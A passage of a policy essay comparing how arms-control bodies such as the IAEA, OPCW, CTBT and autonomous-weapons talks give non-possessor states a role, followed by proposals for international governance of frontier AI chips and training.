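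A voluntary process should be easier for possessors to join, and the United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. Ariga (2026), in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, reports that more than 60 states endorsed the documents at The Hague and at Seoul in 2024, but that only 35 of the 85 states attending did so at A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Neither the United States nor China was among the 35.

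Ariga gives two reasons for the decline. Governments fear that restraint will leave them behind their rivals. Some are also unsure how their relations with Washington or Beijing will develop, so they avoid principles that might later embarrass them. Making the commitments voluntary solves neither problem. An ally can pressure a government over a declaration just as it can over a treaty.

REAIM's two founders are also important suppliers, one of lithography machines and the other of memory chips. REAIM does not use their position as suppliers, and states that supply nothing important can take part on the same terms. Ariga suggests that supplier states could do more through Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, by making access to shared projects conditional on common standards for testing AI and reporting incidents. That might put more pressure on developers, but it would move the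 discussion to a group that excludes most of the states at risk.

### The autonomous-weapons talks

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them in the CCW since 2014, under the same consensus rule that frustrated supporters of a landmine ban in the 1990s. By late 2026 most of them wanted a binding agreement. That October, 163 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The campaign later listed 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

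Before the CCW's review conference in November, an ambassador from Peru proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, notes that a group of seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had wanted a draft a year sooner.

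*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a treaty gave up one element after another on the last night to win over Russia and the United States. Løvold works for Lex International and clearly favours a treaty. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft proposed only to "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

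Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States had preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

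Both reactions are reasonable. The experts now have a text to produce and a deadline, which is more than they would have had from a general discussion. But each of the 128 parties can still refuse to make the text binding, and the majority got no promise in return for its concessions, all of which it made before the real negotiation began.

### What non-possessors gained

The gains differ a good deal between forums, and so does the part that possessors played.

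| Forum | Possessors' part | What non-possessors gained |
|---|---|---|
| Ban treaty | Boycotted it | A binding ban on themselves and a programme for test victims |
| Landmine convention | Many joined, but the largest stayed out | Destroyed stockpiles and fewer casualties, with recent losses of members |
| Resolution 80/23 | Voted against or abstained | A published standard, and a place on the Assembly's agenda |
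| REAIM | Joined at first, then mostly held back | Practical guidance and contact with industry |
| Autonomous-weapons talks | Took part and weakened the text | Two more years of drafting, with no promise of binding rules |

Only the landmine convention clearly reduced the number of weapons, mainly because many of its members owned mines. In the other forums, affected states mostly gained information, attention and agreed language. These gains are worth having, particularly for test victims, whom the NPT does not address, but they fall well short of what a country facing famine after a war between other states might reasonably ask for.

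Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may now copy the landmine campaign and negotiate outside the CCW, as Løvold expects. Such a treaty could include many states that have the weapons or could soon build them, since armed drones are far cheaper and more widespread than nuclear missiles. But countries near Russia may be reluctant to give up a weapon that Russia keeps, the same problem that drove five members out of the landmine convention. Poland, which was already leaving that convention, abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons.

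## How institutions can give non-possessors a role

Summits and resolutions give governments a chance to object. A permanent organisation can give them a firmer role, such as a seat on a decision-making body, a veto over when a treaty takes effect, or part-ownership of a factory. Governments have tried all of these in nuclear, chemical and missile control, and some founders reserved a place for producers of materials.

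### Seats on the IAEA's Board of Governors

Every member of the IAEA has a vote at its annual General Conference, but a smaller Board of Governors oversees the inspectors and decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. Under Article VI of the IAEA's statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members with the most advanced nuclear technology, including the production of source materials, chiefly natural uranium and thorium. If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. These designations currently fill 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members by region for two-year terms, and they cannot be re-elected for the following term.

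A state earns a designated seat through its nuclear industry, and weapons are not among the criteria, so suppliers without weapons have served alongside possessors from the start. Of the ten most advanced members on the first Board, in 1957, only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. The other seven were France, Canada, Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa.

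*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs the negotiations over the original statute from the agency's archives. That statute did even more for suppliers, giving two further Board seats in turn to Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal as producers of source materials, and one to a provider of technical assistance. Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had supplied much of the uranium for the first American bombs, argued that the producers were entitled to seats because without them "there would be no Agency". Denmark worried about a new division of nations into unequal groups. India warned that a Board run by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

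The producers' seats lasted 16 years. The NPT had given the agency much more to do, and in 1968 a conference of states without nuclear weapons asked for a more representative Board. Members voted in 1970 to abolish the special seats and enlarge the Board from 25 to 34, effective in 1973. Uranium production still counts towards a designated seat but does not guarantee one. Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country, yet for three decades it could not stand for election because the elected seats are regional and no regional group would admit it. The Far East group admitted it only in late 2025, after Kazakhstan had announced that it would run against the Philippines for a seat. Twelve members still do not belong to any regional group.

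Small states without much nuclear industry get a turn on the Board, but they may wait a long time. In 1977 Pakistan calculated that countries in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average between terms, against less than six elsewhere. A 1999 amendment would enlarge the Board to 43 seats, but two-thirds of the agency's members must accept it, and according to Mayhew only 68 had done so by 2025. The number required rises as countries join the agency, and went from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025. At two acceptances a year, slightly faster than the actual pace, the remaining 52 would take 26 years.

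The 1999 amendment also requires 90 percent of those voting to approve a list that assigns every member to a region. Arab governments said in 1998 that they could not accept a list that placed Israel in their region before a peace settlement. A seat formula in a founding treaty is evidently hard to revise, and an AI institution modeled on the Board would have the same problem.

### Chemical industry and region at the OPCW

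Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Every party to the convention is a member, and the other members cannot expel it. The members elect a 41-seat Executive Council for two-year terms. Each region has a fixed number of seats, and as a rule some go to the countries in that region with the most significant chemical industries.

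| Region | Seats | Seats for leading chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 10 | 5 |
| Asia and Latin America, alternating | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

Countries compete for the industrial seats only within their own region, so an African state with a modest chemical industry can qualify without outranking Germany. The other 25 seats are open to countries with hardly any chemical industry. Giving industry some weight makes sense because companies that have never made a weapon bear much of the burden of the convention. They have to declare what they make and admit inspectors.

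States that once had large stocks of chemical weapons received no permanent seats on the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Russia had declared almost 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, more than any other country, but it lost its seat in a November 2023 election in which Eastern Europe had more candidates than places. A possessor is unlikely to lose its seat this way at the IAEA, because the outgoing Board designates the states most advanced in nuclear technology again each year.

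The two bodies also count votes differently. The OPCW's council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, for substantive decisions, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The IAEA's Board usually needs only a majority of those present and voting, so a government can abstain to avoid offending a powerful partner and still let a decision pass.

### The 44 ratifications that the test-ban treaty needs

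The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions. It takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can stop it from taking effect.

The negotiators chose the 44 by formula. According to *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, an article-by-article analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' website, a country had to belong to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, and appear on an IAEA list of countries with power or research reactors. A country that runs a reactor has some of the materials and trained staff that a weapons programme would need. The analysis calls this link to nuclear testing "reasonable, albeit indirect". The formula brought in all five nuclear-weapon states and the countries close to having a weapon, without singling any of them out. It also brought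 in Bangladesh, Colombia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had small research reactors.

A government about to give up nuclear testing wants to know that its rivals will do the same, and a test ban treaty's participation condition is partly meant to assure it of that. Britain, China and Russia insisted that the 44 states required to ratify include India, Israel and Pakistan. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international federation of doctors against nuclear war, describes fears in 1996 that requiring all 44 ratifications would endanger the treaty. India blocked consensus in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India could still prevent the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

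The table in the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the organisation preparing to run the treaty, shows 35 of the 44 ratifications in place. Sorting the countries by whether they have nuclear weapons gives this result:

| | Nine possessors | 35 non-possessors |
|---|---|---|
| Ratified | Britain, France | 33 states |
| Signed but not ratified | China, Israel, Russia, United States | Egypt, Iran |
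| Not signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan | None |

Nearly all the non-possessors on the list have ratified, and most of the remaining vetoes belong to states with weapons. But even if all nine possessors ratified, Egypt and Iran would also have to.

Some countries with strong reasons to oppose testing have no such power. CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) reports that Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, completing the treaty's membership in a region that three nuclear powers had used for tests. Tonga's ratification did not bring entry into force closer, because Tonga is not one of the 44 states that must ratify first. The same was true of the Marshall Islands and of Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out more than 450 tests. Kazakhstan had reactors but was not on the list because it did not belong to the Conference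 on Disarmament in 1996.

Giving many countries a veto is risky even when each is likely to ratify. If each of 44 states ratified independently with probability 0.98, the chance that all would do so would be 0.98⁴⁴, or 41 percent. Real decisions are not independent, and here that has made matters worse. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Russia cited the American failure to ratify when it withdrew its own ratification in November 2023. That withdrawal cut the number of ratifications among the 44 from 36 to 35. In a declaration on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the treaty's supporters regret the withdrawal and "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the hold-outs. None of the 44 has ratified since Indonesia did in 2012.

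The IAEA's statute had an easier condition for entry into force. It needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, and it came into force nine months after it was signed. If each of five named states has an 80 percent chance of ratifying, again independently, there is a 94 percent chance that at least three will ratify but only a 33 percent chance that all five will.

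The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 countries. By late 1996 it had reached that number without the United States or Russia, and it was due to take effect the following April. American chemical firms then faced trade restrictions, and the US government faced exclusion from the council while members were setting up the organisation. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. A treaty that can start without a possessor may put more pressure on that possessor than one that has to wait for it, provided that the possessor would lose a lot by staying outside. A nuclear-armed state would lose much less by being excluded from the test-ban treaty.

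The veto over entry into force also gave most non-possessors little influence over the treaty's content. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes how, in 1996, the five nuclear-weapon states made deals on what the treaty would forbid and how to verify it. The preamble was one of the few parts that others still hoped to change. Being able to reject a finished treaty is a poor substitute for helping to draft it.

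The treaty is already useful. At the end of 2025 its monitoring network had 293 certified stations out of a planned 321, and 89 countries host or will host parts of it. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect, which matters because small underground explosions are hard to detect from a distance. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of having already done so, which both deny. An inspection is the obvious way to check such an accusation, but all three governments are among those holding up the treaty.

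### The missile regime and the Hague Code of Conduct

A country can join the Missile Technology Control Regime only if all 35 partners agree. China applied in 2004, and the partners did not admit it because they doubted its export controls. The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation is open to any state. Members of the missile regime prepared the first draft, then invited all other states to negotiate it. The code began with 93 countries in November 2002 and now has more than 140.

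Partners in the missile regime have to limit their sales and trust one another with information about the sales they have refused. Countries in the Hague Code instead promise to restrain their development of ballistic missiles, publish an annual statement about their missile and space-rocket programmes, and announce launches in advance. These promises are not legally binding and do not cover cruise missiles or drones.

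An African or Pacific country with no missile industry has almost no chance of joining the Missile Technology Control Regime, but it can join the Hague Code of Conduct and question others at the annual meeting in Vienna. The advance notice of launches that the code calls for also reduces the chance that somebody mistakes a test for an attack, which benefits countries that would suffer in the resulting war. But members do not always submit their annual statements, and the code has no penalty for members that don't.

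The code is open to all states, but the countries that worry missile experts most have not joined it: China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. India wanted to enter the missile regime, and subscribing to the code helped its application. It joined both in June 2016. A closed group that offers valuable membership can therefore help an open one grow.

### Voting in a council of twenty

How much influence a seat gives a state depends on the voting rule. For example, a hypothetical council might have 20 members with one vote each: 3 possessors, 5 suppliers and 12 affected states.

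Under consensus, any one of the 20 can block a decision. Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal needs 14 votes, so the 12 affected states can outvote all three possessors with the help of two suppliers. Blocking a proposal takes seven votes, so the possessors need at least four allies.

The council could also require a majority within each group, which means 2 possessors, 3 suppliers and 7 affected states. Two possessors, three suppliers or six affected states could then block a proposal, and no group could impose a decision on the others.

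| Proposal | Possessors for | Suppliers for | Affected states for | Consensus | Two-thirds | Majority of each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessors must report accidents | 0 | 3 | 12 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Suppliers must stop selling to outsiders | 3 | 1 | 10 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Inspectors may visit factories | 2 | 3 | 7 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| All members pay into a victims' fund | 2 | 5 | 12 | Fails | Passes | Passes |

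The proposal on factory visits passes under group voting with only 12 votes in favour, fewer than a two-thirds rule requires, so group voting is not simply stricter. It favours proposals with some support in every group over those with overwhelming support in the largest group. It also protects suppliers, because under the two-thirds rule the possessors and affected states could make them give up their sales.

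Outvoting the possessors may achieve nothing if they can ignore the result. Fifteen members can pass a rule requiring possessors to report accidents, but if all three possessors voted against it, someone still has to make them comply. The group rule produces fewer decisions, but each has the support of most of the states that must carry it out.

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, has a council of 36 member countries. Four are chosen from the largest consumers of the minerals, four from the biggest investors in seabed mining, and four from countries that export the same minerals from mines on land and could lose business. The developing countries among the other 24 form a fourth group. If the council can't reach consensus, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of the votes and fails if a majority in any of these groups opposes it. Three exporters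 can therefore block a decision that every other member supports. The arrangement persuaded many industrial countries to join in the 1990s, but by July 2025 the council had spent more than a decade on rules for commercial mining without finishing them.

Someone also has to decide which states belong to which group. Japan could plausibly claim to be a supplier or an affected state, and the choice affects who can block a decision. If two of the five suppliers in the toy council moved to the affected group, any two of the remaining three could block. Members of a small group have reason to keep it small. Kazakhstan, for example, spent 30 years asking to join one of the IAEA's regional groups.

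### How inspectors protect secrets

A supplier may accept factory inspections more readily if competitors cannot learn confidential information from them. When civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors need to see more, so that information needs better protection.

The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to take instructions from any government or to disclose industrial secrets. It also lets a state send its own officials along with the inspectors, as long as they do not cause delay. But it gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need. Governments narrowed this access considerably in the 1971 model safeguards agreement for the NPT. Under that agreement, routine inspections take place at agreed points in a plant. A state can have inspectors read sensitive design documents on its own premises, and it can ask them to measure only what enters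 and leaves a commercially sensitive step.

Inspectors can treat an enrichment plant as a closed box by comparing the uranium-235 that goes in with the uranium-235 that comes out. Natural uranium contains about 0.711 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Suppose 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 711 kilograms of uranium-235, enter the plant. The plant produces 10 tonnes of reactor fuel at 4.5 percent, containing 450 kilograms, and 90 tonnes of waste at 0.29 percent, containing 261 kilograms. These amounts add up to 711 kilograms, so the inspectors can tell that no uranium-235 is missing without learning anything about the centrifuges.

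But the sums would also balance if the operator had secretly brought in extra uranium and enriched it. To rule that out, inspectors have to enter the halls where the centrifuges run, which is where the secrets are. In 1983 Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, West Germany and the United States worked out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency. Inspectors may enter at short notice a limited number of times a year, along an agreed route. They can see whether anyone has rearranged the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium, but they do not look inside the centrifuges. Four of the six countries had no nuclear weapons. Because these four owned the technology, they knew best what inspectors needed to see and what competitors would want to see.

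The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for "managed access" when inspectors visit a site that holds secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The hosts may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. They may also limit laboratory tests to checking for listed chemicals, so that the results do not reveal how a commercial product is made. Inspectors can choose rooms at random when they cannot see them all. The host must make a reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons.

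None of this removes the risk. American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, which confirmed many governments' suspicions about inspectors. Protective rules can also help a state that has something to hide. States may refuse individual inspectors, for instance, and in September 2023 Iran used this right to exclude several of the agency's most experienced enrichment specialists.

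### Who decides that a state has broken the rules

The NPT has no court or council of its own. Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board tells the state to remedy the breach and informs all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted no, which shows that states without nuclear weapons can help pass a finding that two possessors oppose.

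Non-possessors have much less influence over the penalty. The Board can end the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials, and the General Conference can suspend a member's rights by a two-thirds vote. These measures hardly matter to a country that depends little on the agency. Stronger measures, such as sanctions that bind every country, usually need the approval of the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto.

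Chemical weapons inspectors faced the same veto. A joint UN-OPCW team identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria until 2017, when Russia blocked the renewal of its mandate in the Security Council. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible. The investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation. Russia could not prevent the finding, although the suspension was a mild punishment for using nerve gas.

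This was possible because the OPCW's members can vote when they fail to agree. The test-ban treaty has a similar procedure (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). If a conference of the parties cannot reach consensus, its president postpones the vote for 24 hours and keeps seeking agreement. After that, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. This gives a minority time to bargain without letting it block the outcome indefinitely.

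Members also decide whether to send inspectors to a suspicious site. The OPCW's *Executive Council* page describes the council as the main body for resolving concerns about these "challenge inspections" and about alleged use. Any member can demand an inspection, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council, 31 of 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs the approval of 30 of the 51 members of its future council, so a suspected state could avoid one if as few as 22 members withheld their support.

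The chemical rule looks much better for a small state that fears a neighbour, but no state has requested a challenge inspection in more than 25 years. A government that accuses another and finds nothing looks foolish and may face a demand to inspect its own sites in return. Easy access to the procedure does not help much when using it carries these political risks.

### Urenco and the fuel bank in Kazakhstan

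States can also share the technology itself. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo, which set up the joint uranium enrichment business that became Urenco. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and two German energy companies own the rest. A committee of the three governments supervises exports, secrecy and safeguards, and any of them can block a decision. The treaty forbids the joint plants from producing weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons.

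This gives Germany and the Netherlands, which have no nuclear weapons of their own, a veto over part of what a possessor does with a dangerous technology. The veto covers only Urenco, so it gives them no control over the British arsenal. Partners who dislike a veto can also look for a way around it. In 1978 the Dutch parliament held up a Urenco contract to supply fuel to Brazil while it pressed for stricter rules on the plutonium the reactors would produce. The contract eventually went ahead, but the delay strengthened the case in West Germany for an enrichment plant on German soil, which Urenco later built at Gronau.

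Joint ownership also spread secrets among more people. A.Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor in Amsterdam before he took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. In the autumn of 1974 he spent 16 days at the plant in Almelo translating documents about an advanced German centrifuge. The Germans had shared their design with the Dutch, so its security depended on how carefully a Dutch subcontractor vetted its staff.

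Urenco and its partners later separated the use of centrifuges from knowledge of how to make them. Since 2006, a company that Urenco owns jointly with the French nuclear industry has made the machines for both. The French plant runs them as "black boxes", which its operators may not open. A country can host or even own such a plant without learning how to make the centrifuges. This protects the design far better than the arrangements of the 1970s, but it leaves the host dependent on the manufacturer.

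A share in a plant is worth little to a state if another government can block delivery of what the plant produces. In 1975 Iran acquired an indirect 10 percent stake in Eurodif, an enrichment company with its plant in France, and lent it a billion dollars. The two countries fell out after the 1979 revolution, and Iran never received enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have cited the episode ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

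The IAEA set up its fuel bank to solve this problem by putting the fuel under the control of an international organisation. The bank stores 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough for one large reactor's first load, at a metal plant in the Kazakh city of Oskemen. Donors including the United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway and the United Arab Emirates promised about $150 million for it. A third of that came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, with money from the investor Warren Buffett.

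A country can buy from the bank at market prices if political or other exceptional events have cut off its supply and it cannot find another seller. It must have full safeguards in force and no unresolved breach of them. The Board fixed these conditions in advance, and the Director General applies them, so a buyer does not have to win a political vote during a crisis. Kazakhstan hosts the material but does not own it and cannot refuse a sale.

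The idea dates from the agency's founding statute of 1956. Article IX lets members give the agency nuclear material to store and distribute, and does not allow donors to choose which project receives it. Governments largely ignored this provision and sold material directly to one another. When the Board approved the bank in 2010, by 28 votes to none, six developing countries abstained. Some feared that guaranteed fuel would be used as an argument against their right to enrich uranium themselves, although the decision expressly left that right untouched.

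No country drew on the bank in its first five years of operation. A reserve can reassure buyers without being used, so this does not mean the bank has failed. But commercial suppliers have rarely cut off a country in good standing, and a single reactor load would replace little of the lost supply if they began to. The guarantee is most useful to a country that wants reactors and worries about depending on one seller. It does not help countries that want enrichment for prestige or for the option of a bomb.

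### Breadth, depth and the theory of institutional design

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argue that governments choose an institution's features to suit the problem they face. These features include membership (who may join) and control (how members make decisions). Several of the paper's conjectures are relevant to the bodies above.

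| Situation | Design they expect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Members have strong reasons to cheat | Restricted membership | The missile regime admits only countries that its partners trust |
| States disagree about who should gain or pay | Wider membership, which allows more trade-offs | The IAEA combines safeguards with help for developing countries |
| There are many members | Less control for each | The IAEA and OPCW decide by vote |
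| Some members contribute more than others | More control for those members | Designated seats for the most advanced nuclear industries |
| Nobody is sure how the rules will turn out | More control for each | 44 states can block the test-ban treaty |

The test-ban treaty fits the last conjecture but contradicts the one about numbers. With 44 states on the list, each should have had less control, but each got a veto. The theory allows different pressures to have opposite effects on an institution's design. That makes it more realistic but harder to disprove, because almost any design will match at least one conjecture.

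If every country that joins a treaty also gets control over its rules, there is a trade-off between how many countries join and how much each one accepts. Suppose that, of ten countries, the first would accept at most one day of inspection a year, the second two days, and so on up to ten, and that the treaty must set the same figure for everyone. All ten will join only if the figure is one day, which gives ten days of inspection in total. If it is five days, six countries will join and the total is 30. If it is ten days, only one country will join and the total is ten again. If all ten countries write the rules by consensus, the most reluctant one can hold the figure at one day.

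Michael Gilligan objected in 2004 that this trade-off depends on holding everyone to the same standard. If each country in the example accepts as much inspection as it can tolerate, all ten join and the total is 55 days. Safeguards already work a little like this. More than 140 states have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, while others remain under the basic agreement. But the countries that choose the lowest level may be the ones that most need inspecting. Egypt and Saudi Arabia have not brought the protocol into force, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

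Total days of inspection may also be the wrong thing to maximise. A country in the path of fallout gains little from a small group of suppliers with strict rules if it cannot find out what the group has decided. It might benefit more from a broader, less strict agreement that gives it a warning. Suppliers could reasonably prefer the strict group, since one undisciplined seller can undo the restraint of all the others.

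Another criticism is that governments inherit institutions rather than design them afresh, and that states that benefited from the old rules can resist new ones. The history of the IAEA's Board fits this criticism better than it fits the theory. In 1988 a working group tested six formulas for distributing the seats and concluded that no single factor could produce an ideal Board. Members have argued about the number of seats ever since, but the 1970s formula remains in force, with one seat added for China.

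Starting with a small, strict group and admitting others later may not produce an institution with both wide membership and strict commitments. The Hague Code grew quickly after the missile regime's members opened their draft to all states, but its commitments were much weaker than the regime's, and the regime itself stayed closed. The IAEA's members enlarged the Board in 1973, when the NPT had just given the agency new work and it needed the cooperation of states without nuclear weapons. Since then they have added only China's seat, perhaps because no comparable need has arisen. Countries outside a founding group would therefore do well to get the terms of their admission in writing while the founders still want something from them.

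## Proposals for sharing control of frontier AI

No treaty yet regulates the training of frontier AI, so there is no governing board that countries without frontier AI could ask to join. Researchers have drafted several agreements that would create one. Three of them differ most in which countries would join first: those that make advanced chips, the United States and China together, or a group of middle powers without either.

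### The Secure Chips Agreement

Under the NPT, members may sell nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons only if safeguards cover the material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar condition for AI chips. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would export large numbers of the most advanced chips only to states that regulate frontier AI and meet the standards of a new International AI Agency. A government might, for example, have to require developers to show that a training run is acceptably safe before starting it and to protect the finished model from theft.

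The agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so it would not affect phones or ordinary servers. It would bind only its members, but other states could not buy the chips. Belfield thinks only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea need to participate actively. All but the United States are suppliers without the leading AI developers, so suppliers would have a more central role than under the NPT. The participants would also judge whether an importer had done enough.

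Belfield would introduce the checks in stages. Makers would give each chip a unique identity and report every transfer to a registry, which could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Auditors would then visit data centres and ask to see a small random sample of chips. If an owner had secretly passed on 2 percent of its chips, an auditor who asked for 200 would have a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing.

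Future chips could help to show where they are. An inspector's computer would send a chip a coded question and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be no more than about 300 kilometres away. Chips could also need a regularly renewed licence to run, which would make stolen ones useless. Neither feature would affect chips already in use, but Belfield points out that advanced chips go out of date within a few years, so a developer that wants to keep up has to go on buying new ones.

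Affected states would get a route to advanced chips and some share of the benefits the agency is supposed to spread. This improves on ordinary export controls because a country refused chips would know what it has to do to get them. A country too poor to buy the chips would gain little. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement could look as unfair as the NPT, that it would encourage smuggling, and that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

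He expects the agency to start with American allies and without China. If Chinese firms could sell comparable chips without conditions, buyers could play the two sides against each other, as India did with nuclear suppliers in the 1950s.

### The November 2025 draft treaty

Superintelligence means AI that is much better than people at all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system would act as its makers intend, and some researchers think that it could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop its development until it is safe. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, think that could take decades.

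The treaty sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, apart from exemptions such as medical technology |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier when it came out in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The treaty would also forbid using more than 10²³ operations to train existing models further.

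Governments would enforce the limits by controlling chips. An owner could keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without telling anyone. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would take about a week to reach the level that needs approval and two years to reach the forbidden level. Within 120 days, governments would have to find every larger group of chips and move it into a declared building that inspectors can visit. They would update the list of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

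Finding existing chips would be hard, but the treaty would not work without it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the US Department of Justice said it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At the price above, that is roughly 5,000 chips. Even at half speed, 5,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in less than five days.

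Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, only the United States and China would have votes at first. They would form an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. Other members could join the council's discussions by invitation. Scher and colleagues compare the council with the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board has 35 members and usually decides by majority. A council of two would act faster, but it would decide what universities and companies in every other member state may do without giving those states a vote.

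Supplier states would have to track the chips they make, accept inspections and stop selling chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. They would get no council seat in return, although Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join later. Taiwan makes most of the chips but probably could not sign. The draft suggests copying the IAEA's existing arrangement for inspecting Taiwan's nuclear sites, which relies on an agreement that includes the United States.

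Affected states could still use existing AI and, if the treaty worked, would be safer. States that did not join would lose access to advanced chips. Article XII of the draft also lets any member take "necessary and proportionate" action against a state working towards superintelligence, whether or not that state has joined. Except in emergencies, members should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A single member could therefore gather the evidence, judge it and act on it, which ought to worry small countries more than large ones.

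MIRI argues that the treaty could work without every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud computing could monitor and deter the rest. This is more plausible if China joins. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government is willing to sign now, and propose starting with transparency measures.

### A coalition without the United States or China

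A third proposal would let middle powers start a treaty without either of the two governments, which show no sign of agreeing. The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population.

The target is reachable, but it depends heavily on India. The European Union produces about 18 percent of world output and has between 5 and 6 percent of the world's population. India produces about 3.5 percent of output and has nearly 18 percent of the population. Together they would pass both the output and population tests. The EU and Japan would pass the output test but fall far short on population.

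Neither test measures control over the AI supply chain. The coalition could take effect without Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, and losing Indian chip exports would barely affect an American developer. If the founders want leverage, they would do better to add a third test, such as requiring countries that make lithography machines or fast memory to join.

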